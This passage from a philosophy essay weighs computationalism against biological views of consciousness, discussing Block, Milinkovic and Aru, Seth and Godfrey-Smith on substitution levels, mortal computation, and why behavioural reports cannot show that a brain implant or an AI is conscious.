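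A chemical synapse plays a role in the brain's computation, but its molecules have roles too, and a program could also copy those. Block replies that if we keep going down, we eventually reach something that isn't computational, unless the universe is computational at the bottom. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us at which level experience depends on the realiser. Carroll understands Block to be open to consciousness in a system where different chemical reactions performed the same physiological function. If that is right, a lower-level role does matter, and Block needs to explain why a program that copied this role would still leave something out. If he can, computationalism is false. If he can't, his argument only supports using a more detailed program.

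### Computation that can't leave its material

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru redefine computation. Their own summary, *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, published by Research in Estonia, describes three features of computing in brains. It mixes discrete events, such as a neuron firing, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. It has no level that separates the algorithm from the machinery running it. The need to save energy shapes all of it. They write that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate", so a digital computer that reproduces the brain's outputs is computing in a different way. They don't restrict consciousness to carbon-based life, but they think that if consciousness depends on this kind of computing, improving digital AI may not be enough to produce it.

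A digital machine can simulate continuous change only in steps, but the steps can be as small as one likes. Suppose the voltage across a membrane decays at a rate proportional to its size, so that about 36.8 per cent remains after one unit of time. A program that takes ten steps, removing a tenth of what is left at each, gets 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9 per cent. With a hundred steps it gets 36.6 per cent, and with a thousand it is within 0.02 of a percentage point. In some systems such errors grow quickly, but the effects of a brain's own noise would grow quickly there too. It would be strange if experience depended on digits that this noise constantly changes.

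The claim that brains lack separate levels can be tested. Seth describes measures of whether a high-level description is "closed", meaning that finer details wouldn't improve predictions at that level. A description of a working computer's bits is closed, because small differences in voltage don't affect the bits. If two brains with the same pattern of firing but different chemistry then fired differently, a description of the firing alone wouldn't be closed. That would be a serious problem for a doctor who planned to copy only the firing, but the doctor could copy the chemistry too.

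Seth discusses a related puzzle about "mortal" computations, which can't be separated from the hardware that performs them. If consciousness requires a mortal computation, an ordinary computer can't be conscious. But it could simulate one, and on some versions of computationalism a good enough simulation would be conscious too. Milinkovic and Aru must also decide whether a sufficiently detailed simulation would be conscious. If it would, their theory implies that the patient should choose a very fine substitution level. They seem to think it wouldn't, because a brain computes in physical time, through real flows of ions. If so, they reject Marchal's computationalism, in which any universal machine would suffice, although they call their own view computational.

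### What could count as evidence

Seth notes that every system we know to be conscious is alive, and he thinks this makes biological naturalism no more speculative than computationalism. But these systems also have brains or other nervous tissue and, according to computationalists, run complex programs. As long as all the known examples share these features, we can't use them to tell which feature matters for consciousness.

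An experiment could separate computationalism from Block's view, but behaviour alone wouldn't show which is right. Suppose surgeons replaced the part of someone's brain that handles colour with a chip, then asked what they saw. If the person said that colour had disappeared, a computationalist would conclude that the chip hadn't done the neurons' job. If the person reported no change, Block could reply that any chip that did the job would produce that report, whether or not the person experienced colour. If chips repeatedly failed unless they included some part of a neuron's metabolism, this would show that the part affects what the brain does, as Godfrey-Smith expects. That would be evidence about the right substitution level, but it wouldn't show that no such level exists.

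For the same reason, none of these authors would accept a machine's conversation as proof that the machine is conscious. Godfrey-Smith says that large language models lack a point of view and the brain's rhythms. Seth thinks consciousness is unlikely in AI as it is now developing, and more plausible in systems that are more like brains or living things. He expects some AI systems to seem conscious even to people who are sure they aren't, just as two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after they have been measured.

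Because defenders of the biological view don't trust reports, they also face an objection that critics raised against integrated information theory. If a copy without experience would make the same reports as we do, our own reports become poor evidence of experience. Block has to answer this objection if he allows that such a copy is possible. Godfrey-Smith can avoid it because he denies that anyone could replace all of a person's living neurons without changing the person's behaviour.
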